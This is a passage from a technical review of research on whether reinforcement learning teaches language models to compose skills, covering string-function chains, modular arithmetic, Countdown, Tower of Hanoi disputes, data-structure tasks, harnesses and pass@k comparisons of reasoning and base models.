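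Yuan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same pairs by imitation, repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions. This copy reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. One possible reason is that imitation uses only the successful attempts, while reinforcement learning also makes the steps in failed attempts less likely. This difference could matter a lot for a model that often stops after one function, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

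### Transfer to Countdown and repeated attempts

The string training also improved performance at Countdown, the number game from the first section, even though the model had no reinforcement learning on that game. A model fine-tuned only on the game's basic skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Adding reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to around 20%, and adding it on both single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved about 6% and the others almost none. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

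It isn't clear what transferred from the string problems to Countdown. String problems state which functions to apply, so practicing them can't teach a model to choose operations, as Countdown requires. The string training may have taught the model to keep working after its first step. It would then try more sequences of operations, which would help even if it got no better at choosing them.

Yuan and colleagues then compared the models over many attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the base model caught up on single functions and pairs, but the gap widened on longer chains. For five functions, the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

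They see this as clear evidence of a new skill, against the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. The gap shows that the base model had very little chance of solving many of these problems, but pass@k can't distinguish an absent skill from an extremely rare one. If the base model solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it would have about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. Training that made success a hundred times as frequent would raise that chance to nearly 100% without adding anything the base model couldn't already do.

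### Selecting a method and getting better at it

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, so 7 + 3 + 10 is 9. Each problem assigns random labels to the eleven numbers, which makes it harder for the model to rely on sums it learned in pre-training.

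Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result. Inversion problems give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number. For example, an inversion problem in arithmetic modulo 11 might ask which number gives 3 after adding 3 and then 1. Working backward, 3 − 1 is 2, and 2 − 3 is 10, so the starting number is 10. The forward method applies the operations in the order given, which suits evaluation, while the backward method undoes them from last to first, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but the unsuitable one requires algebra with an unknown.

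The team fine-tuned the model on 2,048 worked problems of two to five steps. One version saw only forward solutions and one only backward solutions. A third saw both, with the method for each problem picked at random. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on problems of six to nine steps:

| Worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
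|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both methods | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The models with one method learned to solve only the problems that suited it. After training on long problems, the backward-only model solved 96.0% of inversion problems but only 11.6% of evaluation problems, barely above the 9% expected from guessing among the eleven answers. It never learned the forward method during reinforcement learning.

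Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the first source of improvement *strategy selection*. The mixed model initially chose its method largely without regard to the task, but within about 40 training steps it had learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward one for inversion. The second source, *strategy improvement*, means carrying out a known method more reliably. It took longer and required harder problems. Training on problems of two to five steps, the range the models had already seen, made both single-method models slightly worse on long problems.

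The team used a classifier to identify the method in each trace, and credits most of the mixed model's gain to choosing the right method. Judging by the accuracies, getting better at using the methods may have played a larger role than that. Before reinforcement learning, the forward-only model solved 97.1% of long evaluation problems and the backward-only model solved 38.9% of long inversion problems. A model that always picked the suitable method but was no better at using it would therefore score about 68%, which is 21 points above where the mixed model started and 28 points below where it finished. This estimate is rough because the mixed model may not have been as good at each method as the specialists.

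Selection can also make an existing behaviour more common. When the researchers raised the share of evaluation problems in training from half to 75% and then 90%, the share of forward solutions rose to match. They suggest that the growth of backtracking in reasoning models could have a similar cause, with more problems turning up during training where an existing habit is useful.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' composition experiment used multi-part problems in which the answer to one part is an input to the next. For example, part 1 might ask which number gives 5 when multiplied by 5 (the answer is 1), and part 2 might ask which number gives 1 when added to the answer to part 1 (the answer is 0). Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped substantially if the earlier worked examples had included two-part problems. If those examples had included only separate evaluation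 and inversion problems, accuracy didn't improve at all, even though the model had the individual skills. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but doesn't teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with what Yuan and colleagues found.

### Combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, also used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and theirs did learn to combine separately taught skills. The skills were recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt. The facts came from invented biographies. A question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt says who the editor is, and the model has to recall the rest from training.

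The team compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on these mixed questions. One was to fine-tune it on each skill separately, and the other was to fine-tune it on mixed questions from the start. The tests had three levels. The easiest used sequences of relations that had appeared in training, such as "business partner, then occupation", but with different people. The next put familiar relations in new sequences. The hardest, which the paper calls zero-shot, included at least one relation that no training question had used. Accuracy on mixed questions after reinforcement learning was as follows:

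| Model and preparation | Familiar sequence | New sequence | Unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, separate skills | 82.0% | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, mixed questions | 79.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, separate skills | 74.9% | 58.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mixed questions | 83.8% | 71.5% | 17.1% |

Separate preparation was clearly better for unfamiliar relations. Over three Qwen runs with different random seeds, it averaged 48.8%, compared with 31.5% for the alternative, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. But it gave no advantage on new sequences of familiar relations, which test composition most directly, and the Llama model did worse on these with separate preparation.

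Models that had learned only to recall facts, or only to read them from the prompt, improved much less with the same reinforcement learning than the model that had learned both skills separately. Starting accuracy was a poor guide to how much a model would gain. Models fine-tuned on 10% or 20% of the mixed questions started at about the same accuracy as the model with both separate skills, but they gained almost nothing, while that model's accuracy nearly doubled.

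The model's errors also changed. Before reinforcement learning, when it got a question wrong, its first mistake involved a fact in the prompt 86% of the time and came, on average, less than a fifth of the way along the chain. Afterwards, the first mistake involved a remembered fact 70% of the time and came almost three-quarters of the way along. So the model had largely learned to switch from one source of facts to the other, and recalling facts had become the main difficulty.

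Rewarding the separate skills raised accuracy on unfamiliar relations only from 24.1% to 27.9%, and accuracy on familiar sequences fell from 35.2% to 28.4%. Imitation did better here than in the string experiment. A model fine-tuned on both separate and mixed questions, without reinforcement learning, reached 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, compared with 50.9% for a model that learned the separate skills first and then had reinforcement learning on mixed questions. Fine-tuning on mixed questions alone gave 18.4% in one of the paper's tables and 7.8% in another, apparently for the same set-up. How well imitation works therefore seems to depend heavily on what the examples contain.

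### Why the string and arithmetic results may differ

No experiment has settled why composition emerged from reinforcement learning in Yuan and colleagues' study but not in Krishnamurthy and colleagues', so the explanations here are inferences from the differences between the two set-ups.

Model size might explain the difference, since the Llama model has about five times as many parameters as the Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but this doesn't rule out model size, because their models already knew how to chain facts before reinforcement learning began. Each separate skill involved chains of two to five facts, written out one at a time, so the models only had to do the same across two sources. Before any reward, they already got between 24% and 35% of mixed questions right. This fits the arithmetic finding that some composition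 has to come first.

The experiments also started reinforcement learning on problems of different depths. Yuan's team began with two functions, and Krishnamurthy's with three to five parts. The difference in difficulty could be large, since Yuan's base model solved about 5% of three-function problems and 1% of four-function problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, training on final answers succeeds on long problems only with enough short ones. The missing test is to train the arithmetic model on two-part problems by reinforcement learning alone.

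The number of functions combined in the first training problems affects how often an attempt earns a reward. If every attempt at a problem fails, reinforcement learning has no successes to compare with the failures. Yuan's base model probably solved around 15% of problems combining two functions, judging by how little imitation training changed its score. If all problems were equally hard, a 15% success rate would give 93% of them at least one success in 16 attempts. At 1%, the rate for problems combining four functions, only 15% would have one.

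Rewards in the arithmetic experiment can't have been that rare, because there are only eleven possible answers. A random guess is right 9% of the time, so with the eight attempts per problem that Krishnamurthy's team used, guessing would succeed at least once on about 53% of problems. But rewards for lucky guesses carry no information about chaining.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a theorem that helps to make this precise. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common if the model already does it sometimes and if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that don't. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that chain the steps, $r_1$ the success rate of those attempts, and $r_0$ the success rate of the rest. Among rewarded attempts, the share that chain the steps exceeds $p$ by

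$$\frac{p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}.$$

If 1% of attempts chain the steps and half of those are right, the share of rewarded attempts that are chained depends on how often guessing works. Guessing an output string almost never works, so $r_0$ is close to zero and nearly every rewarded attempt is a chained one. When there are only eleven possible answers, $r_0$ is about 0.09, and only one rewarded attempt in 19 is chained. The reward still favors chaining, but the signal is much weaker.

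Other differences could have made a weak signal harder to learn from. Krishnamurthy's team used 1,024 problems in reinforcement learning, while Yuan's team used 50,000. Krishnamurthy's team also added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Yuan's team set to zero. The string problems were written as nested Python functions. Llama was presumably trained on a lot of such code, so its pre-training may have included the examples of composition that the arithmetic model lacked.

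Starting depth and uninformative rewards are probably the most important factors, since they would make even a model that can learn to chain fail completely. If so, the two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning can build composition from a base model that occasionally composes correctly, as long as the reward distinguishes those attempts from lucky guesses.

### Learning single skills from combined examples

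Yuan and colleagues taught single functions first, but they don't claim this order is necessary. Kong and colleagues instead trained only on three-step problems, using 24 of the same functions. They also varied *routing*, their term for which earlier outputs each step receives. For example, the third step might use only the first step's output, or the first and second outputs joined together.

The models learned to apply single functions without practising them alone. Single-function accuracy was 43.7 points higher with reinforcement learning on three-step problems than with fine-tuning on three-step examples only. On new combinations of two to eight steps, accuracy was 40.3 points higher on average.

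In a direct comparison, training on combined problems worked better than training on single skills. The starting model scored 4.8% on new four-step combinations. After 300 updates of reinforcement learning on single functions and routings, it scored 14.8%. After the same number of updates on three-step problems instead, it scored 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which combined training carries over to single skills much better than single-skill training carries over to combinations.

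Kong's team then ran the reinforcement learning without any problems that used one or more of eight functions, and accuracy on chains with those functions fell. Practising the missing functions on their own did little for deeper chains, but adding back combinations that used them recovered much of the lost accuracy. Leaving functions out of the earlier fine-tuning also lowered accuracy. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on new three-step combinations reached 55% when the fine-tuning had covered every function, but only 36% when it had left out four, even though the reinforcement learning covered them all.

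So a model must be trained on each skill before reinforcement learning, but the skills don't have to be taught separately. This qualifies the claim in Cheng and colleagues' title. It is also another reason to expect that large pretrained models can recombine skills, since ordinary text contains many worked examples that combine skills and few that isolate one.

Kong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked best when it used combinations that had not appeared in fine-tuning. It worked worst on new combinations when the fine-tuning examples already included every combination used in the reinforcement learning, because the model had already learned a solution for each problem and had less reason to explore. This overlap made almost no difference on combinations the model had seen in training, so testing on a benchmark that resembled the training data would not have revealed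 the effect.

### When the model has to find the composition

The string, arithmetic and biography problems all state which skills to use and how to combine them, so solving them shows that a model can carry out a composition it is given. Countdown is harder in this respect because the model has to work out which operations to use and how to nest them.

Park and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Yuan and colleagues', for treating composition as simply a longer chain. They distinguish *length generalization*, solving larger problems than those in training, from *compositional generalization*, building a new structure at a familiar size. Their experiment with the held-out A/B + C pattern, described in the first section, tests compositional generalization.

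To test whether the skills carried over to longer puzzles, they trained Qwen models on puzzles with three and four numbers, then gave them puzzles with five and six. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters solved 68%, 68% and 75% of the five-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, and between 41% and 45% of the six-number ones. Model size made little difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model soon produced most of the possible five-number patterns at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably.

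To measure this, Park's team created puzzles by sampling expression patterns almost evenly. The usual generator builds random expressions and keeps those whose results fall between 1 and 99, which strongly favours addition and subtraction. It can also produce A + B + C + D in 120 equivalent ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. A model could therefore score well on its puzzles while being poor at division.

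The structure of the solution affected difficulty even when the number of operations stayed the same. The table shows how often a four-number answer was right when its last operation was a division, grouped by how the numbers were split between the two sides:

| Numbers on each side of the division | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 91% |
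| Three and one | (A − B × C)/D | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

Serial depth can explain why the first group is easier, but not the difference between the second and third groups, which are equally deep. Park and colleagues attribute that difference to a "lookahead bottleneck". To write A/(B − C/D) from left to right, the model has to commit to dividing A by an expression it has not yet written. The effect shrinks as models get larger, and for subtraction it disappears in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 86% with the longer part on the right and 84% with it on the left.

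A chain of thought should avoid much of this difficulty. A solver can write C/D first, then subtract the result from B, and assemble the full expression only at the end. The remaining difficulty is probably finding the intermediate target, which takes planning or trial and error. A model trained by imitation didn't show the same order of difficulty, so the bottleneck seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than the puzzles. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model finds, so patterns that are hard to find get less practice.

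### Where one skill ends and another begins

Inventing the skills lets researchers test each one separately and keep particular combinations out of training. When Yuan's base model failed on a pair of functions it could apply separately, the team knew the problem was combining them. With an ordinary mathematics problem, researchers usually can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it couldn't combine the skills it had, or whether it succeeded because it had seen a similar solution in training.

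Even in these experiments, researchers partly choose what counts as one skill. Cheng and colleagues call recalling facts an atomic skill even when it takes five lookups. Yuan's list includes a function described as a backtracking operator, which tries several transformations until the string contains a digit. The first transformation adds a 1 to the end, so the function never has to backtrack if it is allowed at least one move. A model could learn it as a small search or as the rule "add a 1 if there's no digit" and give the same answers either way.

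Real mathematics doesn't come with a list of functions to consult. Kong and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to real problems by labelling the skills in traces that Qwen3-4B and its reasoning version produced on 643 mathematics questions. The reasoning version used a greater variety of two- and three-skill sequences, as they expected. But broader or narrower labels would produce different sequences from the same text.

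Formal proofs have clearer boundaries because some commands in the proof language Lean split a goal into exactly two subgoals. Park and colleagues used such commands to look for the lookahead bottleneck outside Countdown. In the worked examples used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter theorem prover, 35% of the proofs had most of the work in the second subgoal. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the prover's own proofs of the same problems did, and the share with evenly divided work rose from 51% to 56%. The shift is small, and the team used the worked examples as a stand-in for the model from before reinforcement learning, which they didn't have.

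## Experiments that measure where learned composition breaks down

Most of the models in the previous section did worse as the chains got longer. Part of that decline is simple arithmetic. Suppose every step has to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then completes all $T$ steps with probability

$$p^T.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step chain about 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy. The length at which half of all chains fail grows from 69 steps to 693, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model work through chains ten times as long.

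Checking each step makes a model much more likely to finish a long chain. If a model with 99% accuracy per step catches nine in ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps, its error rate drops to about 0.1% per step, and it finishes 100 steps correctly 90% of the time. Checking only the final answer, and starting again if it is wrong, also works for short chains. At 100 steps, each attempt has a 37% chance of success, so the model needs fewer than three attempts on average. At 1,000 steps it would need about 23,000, while a model that checks every step would succeed on 36% of attempts.

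These figures assume that checking never spoils a correct step. Spoiling one in a hundred would cancel the gain. In *OMEGA*, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, about 38% of the wrong answers at the easiest level came from traces in which the model had found the right answer and then replaced it. Wrong answers are rare at that level, so checking could still do more good than harm. Mistakes in the steps and in the checks may also be related, since a model that has misread a question will tend to approve the steps that follow from the misreading.

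### Long puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi tests long chains with almost no search. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A well-known rule gives every move, and $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on this puzzle and three others. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move.

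The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored close to zero, which the researchers, who work at Apple, called a collapse. Accumulating errors would produce a steep drop like this, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
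| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which suggests an error rate of around 0.1% per move, but when it failed with eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40. With 12 disks, the first mistake came before move 50, although the same model got past move 100 with ten. The models also wrote less reasoning when the puzzles became too hard, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, here or in a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers. This suggests they had trouble carrying out the procedure rather than finding it.

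Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use. The failures started well below that size, but Lawsen argued that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

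Shojaee's team replied in a revised version that the first wrong move came too early for this explanation, typically within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. Abbreviating the answer would leave moves out, but it wouldn't produce an illegal move near the start. Lawsen's result shows that the models know the rule, but not that they can apply it 32,767 times in a row. They could also have memorised the program, which is a standard exercise.

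Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Success still dropped at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

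The dispute over River Crossing is easier to settle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The Apple team had scored models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution. The revised paper keeps only the smaller sizes and reports that the models mostly failed once there were three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

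In the replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, and it also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The larger puzzle only requires repeating one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. So it could repeat a simple pattern for a long time but was less reliable when it had to search for a solution. The Tower of Hanoi needs no such search, but unlike the ferry pattern, it requires the solver to keep track of the disks.

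These collapse points describe models from the first half of 2025. Newer models handle dependent steps better, and GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, got chains of ten lookups right without writing anything. But halving a model's error rate per move lets it solve puzzles with only one more disk. A 20-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves, so even a very reliable model will fail at some size unless it checks its work or runs a program.

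### Training on single operations or on whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), Yu He and colleagues tested whether practising each operation separately lowers the error rate, using data structures such as lists and search trees. For example, the model might have to start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. With positions counted from 0, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

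The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on whole tasks, for the same number of updates. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For most whole tasks, the length is both the starting size of the structure and the number of operations. The results on whole tasks were as follows:

| Structure of the task | Example | Trained on single operations | Trained on whole tasks |
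|---|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated | A series of insertions | Small gain | Clear gain |
| Several skills in a chain | Insertions mixed with deletions | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Branches that merge | Building a segment tree | Close to zero as length grows | Much better, but also drops sharply |

Training on whole tasks also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions, and so did Qwen in a small test on requests that needed several software tools.

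A segment tree splits a list in half repeatedly, then combines the results. To find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in 2, −1, 3, −5, the model works on each half separately. The best sums within the halves are 2 and 3, but the answer is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, which crosses the middle. The model has to add the best sum at the end of the left half to the best sum at the start of the right half. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the separate operations, so the difficulty was in coordinating them.

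Yu He's team explains the asymmetry by the intermediate states that arise during a task. If a model makes errors at a rate $\epsilon$ on single operations, its chance of failing a task with $T$ operations is at most

$$C_T \, \epsilon.$$

The factor $C_T$ measures how much more often a situation comes up during correct solutions than in the single-operation training data. If the two match perfectly, $C_T$ equals $T$, and a 1% error rate over 20 steps gives at most a 20% chance of failure. If some situation is ten times as common in the full task, $C_T$ rises to at least $10T$. In the worst case, a model could handle every list except the one that arises at the last step, so it would do well on single operations but fail every full task.

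Branches add another difficulty because the model has to choose which one to work on next. Single-operation problems don't include this choice, so the bound gives no guarantee for tasks with branches. High accuracy on whole tasks does imply high accuracy on the first operation, because a mistake there usually ruins the whole task. A model that gets 95% of tasks right must get at least about 95% of first operations right.

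The bound shows how bad the failures could be but doesn't identify their cause, and the team graded only final results. The comparison also favours whole tasks, because a problem with ten operations gives more practice than a problem with one. This advantage can't explain much of the gap on segment trees, where performance on single operations was already almost perfect.

Examples of single skills in a prompt can even make a model worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models, most of them older, examples of two word tasks and of their combination. In one case, the model had to replace two words with their opposites and swap them, so that "Rich Humble" became "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the separate tasks generally lowered accuracy on the combination. The models often matched the question to one of the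 separate tasks and did only that task, much as Yuan and colleagues' base model often applied one string function and stopped.

### Harder versions, combined skills and new strategies

A problem can differ from those in training in other ways than length. *OMEGA* uses 40 problem generators to separate three kinds of difference:

| Test | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder version | Counting rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
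| Combined skills | Greatest common divisors of whole numbers; roots of polynomials | Greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| New strategy | Equations that yield to testing likely fractions | An equation that needs a clever substitution |

Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems in each setting improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most on harder versions of the problems. Accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on harder logic puzzles but by only 8 on harder geometry problems. Accuracy on the hardest level of greatest common divisor problems stayed at 3%, even when training included all four easier levels.

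The model usually gained only a few points on problems that combine skills. These problems require more than composition as $f(g(x))$, because the benchmark by design excludes problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. A failure may therefore mean that the model lacked the idea that connects the two skills.

New strategies barely appeared. The largest gain was 10 points, and in the traces, the model still used the familiar method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. For matrix rank, the base model already solved 70% of the problems that needed a different approach, and training lowered this by 30 points. One would expect this if reinforcement learning strengthens a model's preference for whichever method earned rewards in training.

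Four reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were also tested on the benchmark, and their accuracy fell towards zero as problems got harder. An accumulation of small errors doesn't fully explain this. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at matrix problems, calculation took up about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share as difficulty rose. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate at the harder levels.

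### Building harder problems from easier ones

If practice on whole tasks works better, researchers need a supply of them. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes them by linking existing mathematics problems. For example, the first part might define X as the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n - 7| = 3$, so X is 7. The prompt then defines Y as X − 6, and in the second part the model must simplify an expression containing Y. The reward depends only on the answer to the second part.

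Training on two-part problems greatly improved accuracy on three-part ones:

| Qwen3 base model | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this gain probably comes from solving each part more reliably. If errors in the three parts were independent, the smallest model's results would correspond to 74% accuracy on each part before and 89% after. The models also improved on ordinary competition problems, so they had learned more than how to handle the linked format.

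Two controls suggest that the link between the parts matters. Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on unlinked pairs of problems, and it averaged 24.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after training on ordinary problems and 30.3% after training on an equal number of linked ones. When the prompt included the value from the first part, the average was 28.0%. The models also rarely bypassed the first part, as only 0.43% of the attempts examined had a correct final answer and a wrong intermediate value.

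A model can also use composition to produce its own training examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a model solves the parts of a harder problem, a rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. The team found three ways this method can fail.

The simplest reason composition breaks down is that the model makes errors on the parts. In one experiment, small models learned to find routes through grids of connected rooms, starting with single rooms and adding one room per round. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. Multiplying the initial accuracy once per room and averaging over the grid sizes would give about 96% and 25%, so both models did worse than accumulated errors alone would predict.

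The combining rule can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, the model might add 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. Joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule ignores the carry. Discarding such examples let the model improve again, and it still learned to handle carries between blocks.

Correct examples can leave gaps too. In a task of finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the rule for joining two strings took the longer of their longest runs as the answer. It therefore never produced a correct example in which a run crossing the join was longer than any run within either string. Accuracy on such cases fell almost to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer.

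The same kind of gap appeared in a more practical task. Shin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 119 text-processing commands, then had it build pipelines in which each command works on the output of the one before. They left 30 commands out of the multi-command training, so the model practised those only singly. On pipelines of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in combinations during training, 73% when one hadn't, and 46% when none had. The drop measures how much the model depended on having seen the commands combined.

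Imperfect examples still helped prepare a small model for reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never correctly answered problems that chained five of Yuan and colleagues' string functions, so it never received a reward. After brief training on composed examples, only 77% of which were correct, it improved steadily during reinforcement learning. This supports the previous section's suggestion that rare rewards can stop composition from emerging.

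### External programs that manage the steps

A long trace also makes a model read more and more text before each step. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a way to avoid this with a harness, a program that surrounds a model and controls what text each call to it contains. In their preferred design, the long input stays outside the model. The model writes code that divides the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call and combines the results.

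One experiment trained a Qwen model on short tasks, with and without a harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, the model's scores on the long tasks rose along with its scores on the training tasks. The model without a harness also improved in training, but much less of that improvement carried over to the long tasks.

Another experiment measured how much a model's success rate drops when it has to solve several tasks in one trace. The researchers chose 87 tasks that their trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time, then joined them in random sequences of four, where solving one task unlocked the next. If success on each task were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the sequences. It completed 55.2%. After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Without that training,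 suggesting the handoff in the prompt lowered the rate to 47.2%.

The 90% estimate is somewhat high because the researchers picked tasks the model had done well on. But the improvement from 55.2% to 77.5% suggests that much of the loss came from difficulty managing a growing record of earlier work rather than from a missing skill.

Even with the external program, a model still has to learn how to divide a problem. When Zhang and colleagues used the short-task training to prepare a stronger model for eight harder benchmarks with different structures, its average score rose only from 46.1% to 48.5%. Training on artificial tasks raised it to 58.5%, but the researchers had designed those tasks to require the same solution strategies as the benchmarks.

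### Whether chain of thought is a "mirage"

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes the broadest claim about these failures. It argues that models write reasoning that resembles their training data, and that this reasoning works only to the extent that a new question also resembles that data. To test this, the researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then changed the task, the problem's length or its format. Performance was brittle when the changes went beyond the training distribution.

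Such models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and they are trained only on the experiment's data. A large pretrained model's training data covers many more skills, formats and ways of combining steps, so the same change may be much closer to examples it was trained on. Small models don't always fail on longer problems either. Huang and colleagues' one-layer model solved them on a task that suited it.

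The disagreement depends largely on whether the whole problem or only its individual steps must resemble the training data. If the whole problem must, Xu and colleagues' three-part results and the harness experiments count against the claim. Zhang and colleagues call their long tasks "locally in-distribution", meaning each call receives a familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new. If only the steps must be familiar, the claim is compatible with a great deal of recombination.

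The pipeline experiment suggests a position between these two. Familiar steps were not enough, but the model solved nearly half of the pipelines made of commands it had never combined. Without a measure of distance chosen in advance, anyone could explain a success by saying that the problem was close to the training data. Before training the model, Shin and colleagues therefore decided which commands to keep out of the combinations.

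## Comparisons of reasoning models with the base models they were trained from

Researchers can't control what a model learned about ordinary mathematics before reinforcement learning, so they compare the reasoning model with its base model on the same problems. The reasoning model usually does much better on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or mostly made it more reliable at what the base model could already do sometimes.

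### The pass@k test

Most of the evidence comes from giving both models many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Training raises this to 50% on eight problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The average share of problems solved is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
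| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at $k = 32$ attempts. If training had taught the model to solve problems that the base model never solves, the trained model should stay ahead however large $k$ gets.

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one success:

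$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

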